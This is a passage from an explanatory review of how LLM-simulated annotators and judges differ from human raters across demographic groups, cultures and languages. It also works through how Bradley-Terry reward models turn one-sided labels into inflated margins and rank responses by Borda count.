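### How far traits predict dissent

If groups hardly differ in their labels, an annotator's labels can't be much closer to one group's than to another's. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much groups differ in judging sexism. The study used 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each labelled by six people whose gender, age, ethnicity, education and country were known. These traits accounted for about 8% of the variance in the labels, and the content of the tweet for far more. Li and colleagues found a similar share, 2–7%, for harmful requests in PluriHarms.

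Mohammadi and colleagues call this a minor fraction, but it can correspond to a substantial difference. Suppose that half the raters belong to a group that calls a given tweet sexist 64% of the time, and the other half to a group that does so 36% of the time. Each group is 14 points from the overall average of 50%, so group membership explains

$$\frac{0.14^2}{0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 8\%$$

of the variance. (The comparison is rough, since the study's statistical model measures variance on another scale and includes several traits at once.) A gap of 28 points would matter a great deal to the group that loses. Yet even here, 36% of each group disagrees with most of its own members. A developer who checks only whether each group's majority gets its way would miss all of these people.

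### Social-desirability bias

Some errors depend more on a text's content than on who is rating it. Social-desirability bias, a term from survey research, is people's tendency to give the answer that seems most acceptable instead of the most accurate one. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, looked for a similar bias in Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, three open models with 7 billion parameters each. Kotte compared the models' labels with human labels for tweets on six tasks, including hate speech, offensive language and views on abortion.

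The errors went in different directions. Zephyr labelled 73% of the offensive tweets as inoffensive, but only 3% of the inoffensive ones as offensive. On hate speech, Mistral and Qwen labelled 60% and 53% of the non-hateful tweets as hateful. On abortion, all three models used the neutral label too often. Human raters labelled 67.5% of the 280 tweets as opposing abortion, while Zephyr labelled 27.9% that way and Mistral and Qwen 43.9% each. None of the four prompts that Kotte tried corrected the errors across models, and one that stressed safety and fairness lowered Mistral's figure on abortion to 37.1%.

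In the abortion task, the models' labels understate the view that most of the tweets express. A bias towards acceptable answers is therefore different from a bias towards the majority, and may work against it. The models labelled what tweets said and did not choose between responses, so the experiment doesn't show that they would reject a firmly worded reply. If they did, people with firm views on such topics would be underrepresented. Many people with firm views on abortion share a religion, so the bias could affect one religious group heavily on a few questions while barely changing its average over all questions.

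Kotte also found a real case in which errors cancelled out in the total. Zephyr labelled 43.0% of 500 tweets as hate speech, the same share as in the human labels. But it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others, about 68 errors of each kind.

### Which Americans reward models match best

A group bias in a reward model may matter more than one in toxicity labels, because it can carry over to the chat model. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put 493 questions from American opinion surveys to seven open reward models. Elle turned each model's scores $r(q,c)$ for the possible answers $c$ to a question $q$ into an opinion distribution with the softmax function, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options:

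$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

The next step was to compare this distribution, $D_M$, with the answers of each of 60 demographic groups, $D_G$. Over a set of questions $Q$, the alignment between the two is

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\big(D_M(q), D_G(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of answers. The distance $W$ measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far along the ordered answers, to turn one distribution into the other. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

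How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. The ranking of groups by how well they were matched was more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), and much less similar for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). Southerners with less formal education ranked highest, and people with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

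This result is unexpected because chat models leaned strongly towards secular answers in the Community Alignment study. The method may partly explain it. If a reward model scores two answers equally, the method treats its opinion as split 50 to 50. Its alignment is then 0.95 with a group that splits 55 to 45 and 0.60 with a group that splits 90 to 10. If the seven models had only weak preferences about survey answers, they would all best match the groups with the most evenly spread opinions, and the groups would rank in much the same order for every model. That would fit the low ranks of people with extreme political views, who probably agree with one another more. When Elle compared the models with participants in PRISM, the dataset of rated chat conversations, the rank correlations for individual traits were lower, between 0.08 and 0.66, so the consistent order may not extend to people's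 views about chat responses.

The study also cannot show that simulated labels cause the pattern, because the models learned from different mixtures of labels. Starling learned only from an AI's preferences. Zhu, Frick and colleagues write in its documentation, *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, that these came from GPT-4 and that the model probably shares GPT-4's bias towards longer responses. UltraRM learned from GPT-4's judgments and an equal amount of data on human choices from three other datasets. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Reward Model* lists only one training dataset, which Ji, Hong and colleagues describe in *PKU-SafeRLHF* as human preferences.

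Even reward models with "human feedback" in their names can be trained partly on synthetic data. OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback* used two sets of human comparisons and one synthetic set. The version that Elle tested correctly predicted 59% and 67% of the choices in the human sets but 99.85% of those in the synthetic set, probably because something superficial in the synthetic pairs reveals which response was preferred. The training data listed for OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model* is mostly human feedback, though one file's name suggests that it includes some synthetic content.

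The source of the labels doesn't explain how well the models match people overall, either. On PRISM, Beaver had the lowest alignment of the seven, at 0.73, and the larger Pythia model had the highest, at 0.93, although both learned mainly from people. Starling scored 0.89. The models also differ in size and starting language model, and any of these differences could affect the result. To isolate the effect of simulation, a researcher would need to train two reward models from the same starting point on the same pairs, one with human labels and one with AI labels, and compare how well each matches different groups. Lee and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of label but did not break their results down by group.

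## Cultural and language differences between simulated and human raters

A preference that most Mozambicans share becomes a minority preference when a developer pools their labels with everyone else's. Using a simulated annotator may not solve this problem, since developers often use the same model to judge responses for users all over the world.

A model annotator may disagree with local raters because it lacks knowledge that they have. *JuICE* (2026), a test of whether LLM judges notice cultural mistakes, gives the example of a story that presents the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals. The annotator may also know the facts but apply a different standard. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) notes that convenience-store food suggests low quality in the United States, while people in mainland China see it as fresh and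 reliable. Local raters may also disagree among themselves, so that no single label can match them all. More local data can supply missing knowledge, but it can't settle whose standard should apply. When local raters are divided, the label needs to record the division.

### Stories about five African communities

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 people from five African communities to judge AI-generated stories about everyday life with diabetes. Each story had four short paragraphs, each with an image. Language models wrote the stories in English for the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Luo and Kikuyu of Kenya and the AmaXhosa of South Africa, and in Portuguese for the Xichangana community in Mozambique. The raters scored about 40 stories on their own community from 0 to 100 for cultural fit. Five models that can process images, including GPT-5.5,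 scored the same stories on the same scale.

| Community | Raters | Agreement between raters (1 is perfect) | Judges' correlation with the raters' average | Judges' average score minus the raters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
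| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

No judge's scores correlated significantly with those of the AmaXhosa raters after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. With 40 stories, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so a weaker one may still exist. But the larger Qwen model's correlation was 0.87 for the Luo and only 0.29 for the AmaXhosa, a difference too large to be due to chance.

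Disagreement among the AmaXhosa raters doesn't explain the gap, because they agreed with each other as well as the Luo raters did. An average of two raters is less reliable than an average of six, but this explains little of the gap. The reliability of the AmaXhosa average was 0.77, so a judge that perfectly tracked what the two raters had in common would still reach a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.77}$, or 0.88. A more serious problem is that both raters were women aged 25 to 29. They may share views that older people or men in the community don't, and nobody knows how well the judges would have matched ratings from those people.

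The low agreement among the Xichangana raters is also misleading because their scores averaged 24.5 with little spread. They agreed that the stories were poor and differed mainly over how poor. The judges scored the same stories in the 60s. One rater complained that the Portuguese was full of gerunds, as in Brazil, and another that nobody would wear a hat to a medical consultation because it is disrespectful. The judges may have taken fluent Portuguese and plausible details as signs of a good fit.

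Which of these errors matters more depends on what the developer does with the scores. If a judge overrates every Xichangana story by 40 points, the error cancels out when it compares two of them, because a preference label depends only on the difference. For the AmaXhosa, some judges had almost exactly the right average but put the stories in a different order. If the judge's scores and the raters' follow a joint bell curve with correlation $r$, the chance that they order a random pair of stories the same way is

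$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For the larger Qwen model, this gives 84% for the Luo and 59% for the AmaXhosa, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who used the model to label pairs of AmaXhosa stories would get labels only a little better than random.

*JuICE* gives better evidence of missing knowledge, because it removes most disputed cases. Forty-four native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and language errors in 1,050 responses, and the dataset keeps an error only if everyone who checked it agreed. The best judge scored 0.51 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of errors it found with the share of its findings that were right. No judge found more than 48% of the errors people had marked. Judges were better at finding subtle errors when given a list of error types with examples, so some of the failure may come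 from not checking for problems they could recognise.

### How leniency can look like a cultural preference

*Jury Duty* tests more directly whether models apply one culture's standard. Five American and five mainland Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, answered an evaluative question about each of 626 images on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the images show American food, fashion or architecture, and half show Chinese counterparts. An image model generated all of them to keep lighting and composition similar.

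The American raters agreed closely with one another (0.86, where 1 is perfect), and the Chinese raters agreed fairly closely (0.74). But the two groups' average ratings were almost unrelated (correlation −0.12). Both groups recognised which culture an image represented, so their disagreement was about its merits.

Six models, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, then rated the images under ten prompts. The table shows how far their ratings were from each group's, in points on the five-point scale.

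| Images | Average error against American raters | Average error against Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

The models were closer to the Chinese raters overall, entirely because of the Chinese images. Much of this apparent Chinese cultural preference could come from a tendency to avoid low scores. The models gave a 1 or a 2 in only 6–16% of their ratings, and in only 10–24% of their ratings of the 213 images that American raters scored at 2 or below on average.

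Some algebra shows how leniency can produce this result. Let $u$ and $c$ be the average American and Chinese ratings of an image, and $m$ the model's rating. If $m$ is at least as high as both, then the model's error against the American raters minus its error against the Chinese raters is

$$(m-u)-(m-c) = c-u$$

The model's rating cancels out, so the difference depends only on which group was harsher and doesn't measure the model's taste. The researchers deliberately included images that would divide the two groups, and the Chinese raters were more generous on most of these. A program that gave every image a 5 would therefore probably appear to share the Chinese raters' taste on this dataset, and would appear to share the American raters' taste on one where the Chinese raters were harsher.

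Lee, Sharma and colleagues accept this explanation for part of the result but think a real cultural lean remains. When they told the models to answer as an American, five of the six still rated Chinese images closer to the Chinese consensus. This is weak evidence, because even the most effective American persona raised the share of low scores on the harshly rated images to only 22–27%, so most of the leniency remained. Showing the models five rated examples didn't restore the low scores either. A better argument is that every model's ratings also correlated more closely with the Chinese raters', since adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change a correlation.

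The models' apparent leaning changes again when we compare the two sets of images. American raters scored the American images 2.20 points higher on average, and Chinese raters scored the Chinese images 0.85 points higher. The models scored the American images 0.16 points higher, so they very slightly favored the American images even though their scores were closer to those of the Chinese raters. If a developer turned the models' scores into preference labels, the average reward margin would suggest almost no preference, even though both groups of raters had clear preferences in opposite directions.

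### When a country is divided

In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked whether people in 12 countries agree on what counts as bad behaviour by an AI. Sixty people, five per country, each read 31 short scenarios in English. The scenarios were built around 11 questions, such as whether presenting both sides of an issue always makes a response balanced, and whether helping someone with a practical task validates a delusion behind it. Raters answered yes, partially or no.

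The researchers then took each country's most common answer. All 12 countries agreed on one question, and on four others some countries gave opposite answers. A figure caption in the paper suggests even more division, with all three answers appearing on eight questions. Raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotypes than those elsewhere, but overall strictness did not follow region.

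These results are weaker evidence of national differences than they seem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 372 scenarios, with a separate set for each country, so raters in two countries may have answered differently because they saw different scenarios. Each question also received only about 14 labels per country. If 45% of people in every country would say yes, 45% no and 10% partially, chance alone would almost certainly make yes the most common answer in some countries and no in others.

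On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among raters from the same country was 0.54 in Nigeria and 0.52 in Egypt, but 0.36 in the United States, 0.15 in the United Kingdom and 0.10 in France. A different group of five French raters could easily have produced a different majority, and no annotator can reliably match a majority that changes with the sample.

Ayad and colleagues also found that the four judges they tested agreed most with the majority in countries where the raters agreed most with each other, such as Nigeria. Gemini 3 Flash, which they chose for their main experiment, matched the majority label 67.7% of the time overall. They conclude that judges tend towards one standard answer and adjust too little for each country. They may be right, but making a judge choose the French majority's label more often would not represent the many French raters who disagreed with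 it.

Divisions within a culture can also cause judges that otherwise do well to disagree with human raters. In *CURE* (2025), a judge's scores for responses to cultural questions correlated at 0.72 to 0.81 with those of three trained annotators who used the same rubrics. Among the 78 of 400 responses on which the judge and annotators disagreed most, distinctions between subgroups of a culture accounted for 38% of cases, conflicts between norms for 32%, and confusion of length with coherence for 24%.

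### Whether "Western bias" describes the errors

Some evidence supports "Western bias" as a description of what models write. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares models' advice with survey data from the users' countries and finds that the advice leans towards individualism, except for Japan, where the lean is reversed. The audit used only ten prompts, and other language models graded the advice. The paper warns that they may share the lean, which would distort the scores. The secular lean in the Community Alignment survey is also hard to call Western, since that lean left out many Americans too.

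"Western bias" describes the errors of simulated annotators poorly. Model judges tracked the Luo raters closely and agreed well with the majority in Nigeria. In *Jury Duty*, models from both countries' developers were closer to the Chinese raters on Chinese images. Many of the wrong details in the African stories were not Western either. Sadza, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in stories about the Kikuyu, the Luo and the AmaXhosa, and the Mozambican stories used Brazilian Portuguese.

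English-speaking Americans seem better served, though not by a wide margin. *JuICE* contains 661 confirmed errors in 150 responses written for the United States, compared with 815 in 150 English responses for Bangladesh, 907 in 150 for Indonesia and 1,009 in 150 for South Korea.

Calling all of this Western bias also wrongly suggests that one correction would fix it. The judges overrated the Xichangana stories and underrated the Kikuyu ones, so raising or lowering their scores for African stories in general would make the scores more accurate for one community and less accurate for the other. Developers therefore have to check each community separately.

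### The same responses in different languages

A judge may know a culture well but read its language poorly, or the reverse. In *Jury Duty*, switching the prompt between English and Chinese changed the models' correlations with the raters by less than 0.06, and naming a culture in the persona had a larger effect. Researchers isolate the effect of language by translating the same responses and checking whether the verdict changes.

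In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) measured how consistent five judges' verdicts were across 25 languages on five tasks. Agreement averaged about 0.3, where 0 is the level expected by chance, and they concluded that such judges were not yet reliable. This figure exaggerates the problem because every answer they tested was correct. When a judge accepts nearly every answer, its verdicts in two languages would usually match by chance anyway, so this measure can be low even if verdicts hardly ever change. In one question-answering task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and scored only 0.14 for agreement, but those two numbers imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time.

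*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested whether language model judges reach the same verdicts when the language changes. It used 419 pairs of responses from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response in each pair objectively follows the instruction better. A model translated each pair into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, and was told to preserve any mistakes. Four judges then compared the responses in each version. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts differed from the English ones, and every judge was most accurate in English. Excluding 19 items with suspicious translations made little difference.

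When GPT-4.1 Mini judged the Chinese version instead of the English one, about 10% of its verdicts changed from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. But the judges showed no general preference for English text. When Yin asked them to compare a good English answer with its own Chinese translation, they called a tie in 82–98% of cases and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often.

More recent judges are far more consistent on factual questions. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) tested whether judges gave the same verdict in different languages when deciding if a proposed answer to a multiple-choice question was correct. Across 22 languages other than English, GPT-6.1 matched its English verdicts 97.8% of the time on average. Jev, a cheaper model that outputs probabilities for the possible verdicts instead of text, matched its own 93.4% of the time. Jev's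 agreement was 77.5% in Yoruba but 96.8% in Albanian, although both count as low-resource languages, meaning little digital text exists in them.

Across low-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts were right in English but wrong in the other language, while the reverse was true of only 1.4%. Most of the new errors were wrong answers that Jev accepted. Jev was lenient because it understood these languages poorly, and this could harm preference labels more than leniency that raises every score equally. A judge that can't detect what is wrong with a response may choose it for its length or tone.

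Soft labels give the developer too little warning about such cases, because a judge's confidence doesn't fall enough when it understands less. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models of the same kind as Jev in 13 languages other than English. Every model lost accuracy in every language, by 3.5 percentage points on average and by more than 7 in Swahili and Tamil, while confidence generally fell by less. Soft labels on pairs that a judge doesn't understand will therefore often look more certain than they should.

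### Reward models and preferences outside English

Reward models show a similar drop. *mR3* (2025), which introduces multilingual reward models, notes that existing ones perform worse in other languages than in English. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) uses the reward implicit in a model trained on English preferences to score responses in other languages. That reward picked the preferred response 71% of the time in English, 69% in French, 67% in German, 62% in Russian and 61% in Spanish.

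The main multilingual benchmark for reward models is weak evidence of what speakers of other languages prefer. *CroCo* (2026) describes it as a set of prompts and response pairs translated into 23 languages, where a reward model has to pick the better response in each pair. *CroCo* reports that two newer models beat the benchmark's original baselines. But translating a pair doesn't show whether readers of the translation would prefer the same response. If Japanese readers preferred a more indirect answer than English readers did, a reward model that learned this would score lower.

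The same problem affects efforts to make judges more consistent. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) trains a judge on cases where its own verdicts differ between languages. The training improved consistency and accuracy, whereas taking a vote across languages gave unstable results and sometimes did worse than the original judge. Consistency is clearly desirable for facts, but a judge that always chose the same cat reply in Korean and English would be right for both only if Korean and English speakers agreed on which was better.

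Ratings by people who read the responses in the original language avoid this problem. Liu, Fan and Fu also tested their judges on human ratings of responses in 47 language varieties. In pairs with unequal ratings, the judges picked the higher-rated response 72–75% of the time. GPT-6.1, the most consistent judge on factual answers, did so least often. Language may not be the main reason for the remaining disagreement, since even the human-trained reward model in Google's comparison failed to predict about a quarter of people's choices in helpful dialogue.

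### How representative the human alternative is

Human preference data can be just as lopsided. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' responses, is one of the best-known public sources. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a related collection of a million real chats. English accounted for 76.3% of the prompts, although only an estimated 25.9% of internet users speak English. Chinese accounted for 1.8%, although Chinese speakers make up 19.4% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each.

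Zahra and colleagues infer that the site ranks models by what English-speaking early adopters prefer. But their sample contains chats, so it shows which languages people wrote in, not how they voted. Many people also write to chat models in English although it isn't their first language. The imbalance is still large enough to make these data a poor standard for a multilingual judge, because a judge could fail completely in Arabic and hardly lower its overall agreement with the voters.

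Reweighting can't do much about gaps this wide. To match the shares of internet users, a developer would have to count the one Arabic conversation in the sample about 90 times as heavily as each English one, so one person's preferences would represent those of all Arabic speakers. The full collection must contain more Arabic speakers, but they would still be people who chose to use a mostly English website.

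Recruiting raters in each country is a better option, and it is fairly cheap for testing a judge. Ayad and colleagues paid about $3,000 for the 1,860 labels in their final round, or roughly $1.60 each. That is over 500 times what Liu, Fan and Fu paid per response-quality judgment from GPT-6.1, so few developers would label a whole training set this way. But at the same rate, a developer could ask 100 people in one country about a disputed pair for about $160 and learn how opinion there is divided.

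## How a reward model turns one-sided labels into apparent agreement

Few developers ask a hundred people about the same pair, so a reward model can learn how much people agree only from the labels in its training data. Suppose again that seven people in ten prefer the longer cat reply, and that three developers each train a reward model on this pair. The first collects one vote each from many randomly chosen people. The second uses a simulated annotator's token probability, 0.95 for the longer reply, as a soft label. The third uses the same annotator's greedy answer, which is always the longer reply.

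### Three margins for one population

Let $q$ be the average label for the longer reply and $\Delta$ the reward margin in its favour. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -q \ln \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\ln\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(\Delta) - q$. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when the reward model's predicted probability equals the average label:

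$$\Delta = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The first developer's labels average 0.7, so the margin settles at $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The second developer's soft label gives a margin of $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.94. The third developer's labels average 1, so a larger margin always lowers the loss and training never settles at a finite value.

Something else has to stop the margin from growing, such as the end of training or a penalty on large scores (regularisation). *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared scores to the loss, which may otherwise have no minimum. The table shows the margins that this penalty would produce for the cat replies.

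| Labels | Average label | Margin, no penalty | Margin, $\lambda = 0.001$ | Margin, $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual human votes | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Simulator's soft label | 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.91 | 2.69 |
| Simulator's repeated hard label | 1.00 | Grows without limit | 5.83 | 3.91 |

Cutting the penalty to a tenth adds nearly two points to the hard-label margin but almost nothing to the human one. The third developer's margin therefore depends on a training setting and does not indicate how many people would choose the longer reply. A developer who polls a hundred people and keeps only the majority's choice gets the same result, because those labels also average 1.

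Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general version of this for whole datasets. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss brings the reward model's predicted probabilities as close as possible to the share of labels that favour each response in a pair, whether the labels come from people or from an AI system. If a single set of scores can produce all the shares, the probabilities match them exactly. A reward model can therefore fit a simulator's labels as closely as it would fit the public's.

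Often no single set of scores can match the split on every pair. Suppose that 70% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 30% rank them C, B, A, so that every pair splits 70 to 30. A 70% preference corresponds to a score margin of about 0.85. Margins add up, so if A beats B by 0.85 and B beats C by 0.85, A must beat C by about 1.7, which corresponds to 84% of people. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best compromise predicts that 64% prefer A to B, 64% prefer B to C and 76% prefer A to C, instead of 70% for each, even though the data include everyone's votes.

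Most datasets also have only one label per pair, so a reward model has to learn how raters split by pooling similar pairs. If it memorises the labels instead, it will give a large margin to whichever response the one rater chose. Good human data makes the figure of 0.85 possible, but a real reward model may miss it.

### Where a large margin comes from

The second developer's reward model gives a margin of 2.94, which converts to a probability of 95%. The margin would be the same if 95 people in 100 preferred the longer reply, but here it came from one confident model, and the population splits seven to three. A thousand votes that average 0.95 pull the margin towards the same value as a single soft label of 0.95. The thousand votes give the pair more weight in training, but the finished scores don't show how many people voted, or whether anyone did.

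Small margins are ambiguous too. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin, so a margin near zero may mean either that raters are divided or that they are indifferent. Some reward models also estimate how much raters' opinions of a response vary, but pairwise labels can't determine the scale of that estimate. If every average score and every standard deviation doubles, all the predicted preferences stay the same.

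Pairwise labels can also hide how raters disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that, when raters differ, comparisons of two responses cannot identify the underlying mix of preferences. For example, in one town, half the people rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Anonymous votes on pairs look identical in the two towns because every pair splits evenly. Yet everyone's second choice is B in the first town and A in the second. Rankings of all three responses would reveal the shared second choice, and so would a dataset that links each person's votes across pairs.

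### Reward models trained on human votes

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models trained on human labels could identify pairs on which raters disagreed. They trained Bradley-Terry models based on Llama 3 8B, some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every rater's label as a separate example. On 500 new pairs from each dataset, they computed the probability that each model gave to the response it preferred. This measures how decisive the model is, whether or not people agree with it. The table gives the averages for MultiPref.

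| How people labelled the pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every rater's label |
|---|---|---|
| Raters diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most raters saw a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The model trained on majority labels was as decisive about divided pairs as about pairs on which people agreed. Training on every rater's label made the model less decisive about both kinds of pair by about the same amount, so it still did not distinguish them. Both models were less decisive when most raters judged a pair to be a tie, which suggests that they could detect similar responses but not divisive ones.

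Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small margin indicates that a pair strongly divides people. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two Bradley-Terry models scored 0.46 and 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.48 and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. Two much larger reward models, among the best at the time, scored 0.49 and 0.40. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict averaged helpfulness scores gave diverging pairs smaller gaps, averaging 1.22 points compared with 1.57, but it was also no better than chance at identifying the pairs that strongly divided people.

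In the derivation above, individual votes give a divided pair a small margin when the pair has plenty of votes. Zhang and colleagues' result for training on every label seems to conflict with this because they tested new pairs, and their models apparently couldn't predict from the text which of those would divide people. Ni and colleagues' fine-tuned models had the same difficulty with HelpSteer2.

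Rater error probably accounts for some of this result, but not all of it. If many of the splits came from careless clicks, no model could predict them from the text, and similar margins for both kinds of pair would be reasonable. But Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that represent a range of reactions to each response, and the best of these scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The text therefore contains some information about which pairs divide people, and the standard models didn't use it.

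Newer reward models still have trouble when people want different things, even when users state what they want in the prompt. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 of them on sets of four responses in different styles. Each response is paired with a prompt that only that response suits. In a set explaining armed robbery, for example, a terse, formal response matches a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one matches a request for a talk to teenagers at a safety workshop. The best reward model scored the matching response highest 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Language models wrote the responses and prompts and did most of the quality control, so the matches mostly reflect those models' judgments of which response suits which user. Still, if a reward model like these guided a language model's training, a user with an unusual preference can't count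 on getting a suitable answer just by stating that preference.

### Votes that nobody cast

Standard methods can therefore hide disagreement in human preference data too. If a developer keeps only majority labels, replacing the raters with a simulated annotator that always picks the majority's favourite would not change the reward model. The simulator does more harm if the developer would otherwise train on individual votes, because it raises the margin for the cat replies from 0.85 to 2.94 or more.

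Simulation also makes the loss harder to repair. A developer who has kept people's individual votes can retrain the reward model on them, or send the divided pairs to more people. Simulated labels come without individual votes, and rerunning the simulated annotator only produces more of its own answers, so the developer has to recruit human raters to learn what the other three people in ten prefer.

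Even one human vote per pair records some minority preferences. If people split seven to three on each of a thousand pairs, about 300 labels would favor the less popular response. A researcher could later look for a pattern in those labels, such as a preference for shorter replies. The simulator's soft labels would give the less popular responses a combined weight of 50, and its greedy answers would give them none.

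*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of reward models that the company Skywork AI trained on 26 million preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. In the first stage, human raters and language models labelled about a million pairs. The second stage covered tens of millions more with no human annotation. If the best reward model so far gave the existing winner a probability above 0.5, the pair could keep its label. Otherwise, a group of language models chose the winner, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. A further filter used a reward model trained only on human-verified labels.

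The researchers sent every pair that already had human labels to the first stage, so the second stage did not overrule any human votes. But if a developer applied the 0.5 threshold to individual votes on the cat replies, the effect would be much like the label-flipping described earlier. The votes for the shorter reply would go to the language models, and if those models chose the longer reply each time, the next reward model's margin would have no natural limit.

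In an experimental version, the researchers flipped the labels on some of the discarded pairs and added these pairs to the training data. This raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, and the score also rose on the one that tests people's own choices. Minorities could still lose out despite that gain, because a reward model gets the most individual choices right by always predicting the more popular response. Human work was still valuable in this pipeline, since in a smaller test filtering by people raised the average score by 2.3 points, while simple filtering by language models raised it by only 0.1.

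### Groups the reward model can't see

When developers pool votes, the reward model learns a single set of scores from the conflicting labels of raters it can't distinguish. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, most obviously the rater's identity.

They describe a company's chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Some answers explain the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for college. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else. The table adds invented numbers for how much each group benefits.

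| Answer | Benefit to each high-income student (80%) | Benefit to each low-income student (20%) | Average benefit | Share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the grant | 0 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Covers something else | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

Explaining the grant does five times as much good on average, but the reward model scores the other answer higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. The labels would be the same if the grant were worth 2,000 to each low-income student, because a vote records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even which answers have the higher average benefit from comparisons alone. They also note that ignoring strength of feeling has the advantage of preventing a small group with extreme preferences from dictating the outcome.

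With more than two responses, the result is not simply majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Where the loss is lowest, its slope is zero for every response $y$, which means that

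$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big]$$

The left side is the Borda count, the average share of people who prefer $y$ to another candidate $y'$. The right side increases with the score $r(y)$, so the response with the higher Borda count also gets the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited votes and a reward model that can give any score to any response, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately.

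The Borda rule sometimes gives a minority more influence than a majority vote would. For example, the cat replies might also include two curt, almost identical condolences. Seven people in ten still like the longer reply best, then the shorter one, then the curt ones. The other three like the shorter reply best, then the curt ones, then the longer one. The longer reply beats each of the others with 70% of the votes, so its Borda count is 0.70. The shorter reply gets 30% against the longer one and 100% against each curt one, for an average of 0.77. The shorter reply therefore scores highest, although most people prefer the longer one.

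This influence depends on how many curt replies are among the candidates. With only one, the shorter reply's count falls to 0.65 and the longer reply comes first. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates a particular problem for language models, which tend to produce many versions of the same answer.

One-sided labels remove the minority's influence altogether. If a simulated annotator always picks the majority's favourite, the longer reply wins all three of its comparisons and gets the highest score. Soft labels of 0.95 instead of 0.7 also put the longer reply first, with a Borda count of 0.95 against 0.68 for the shorter. Human labels produce this result too if the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common in prominent systems. The voting rule then becomes Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head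 contests they win.

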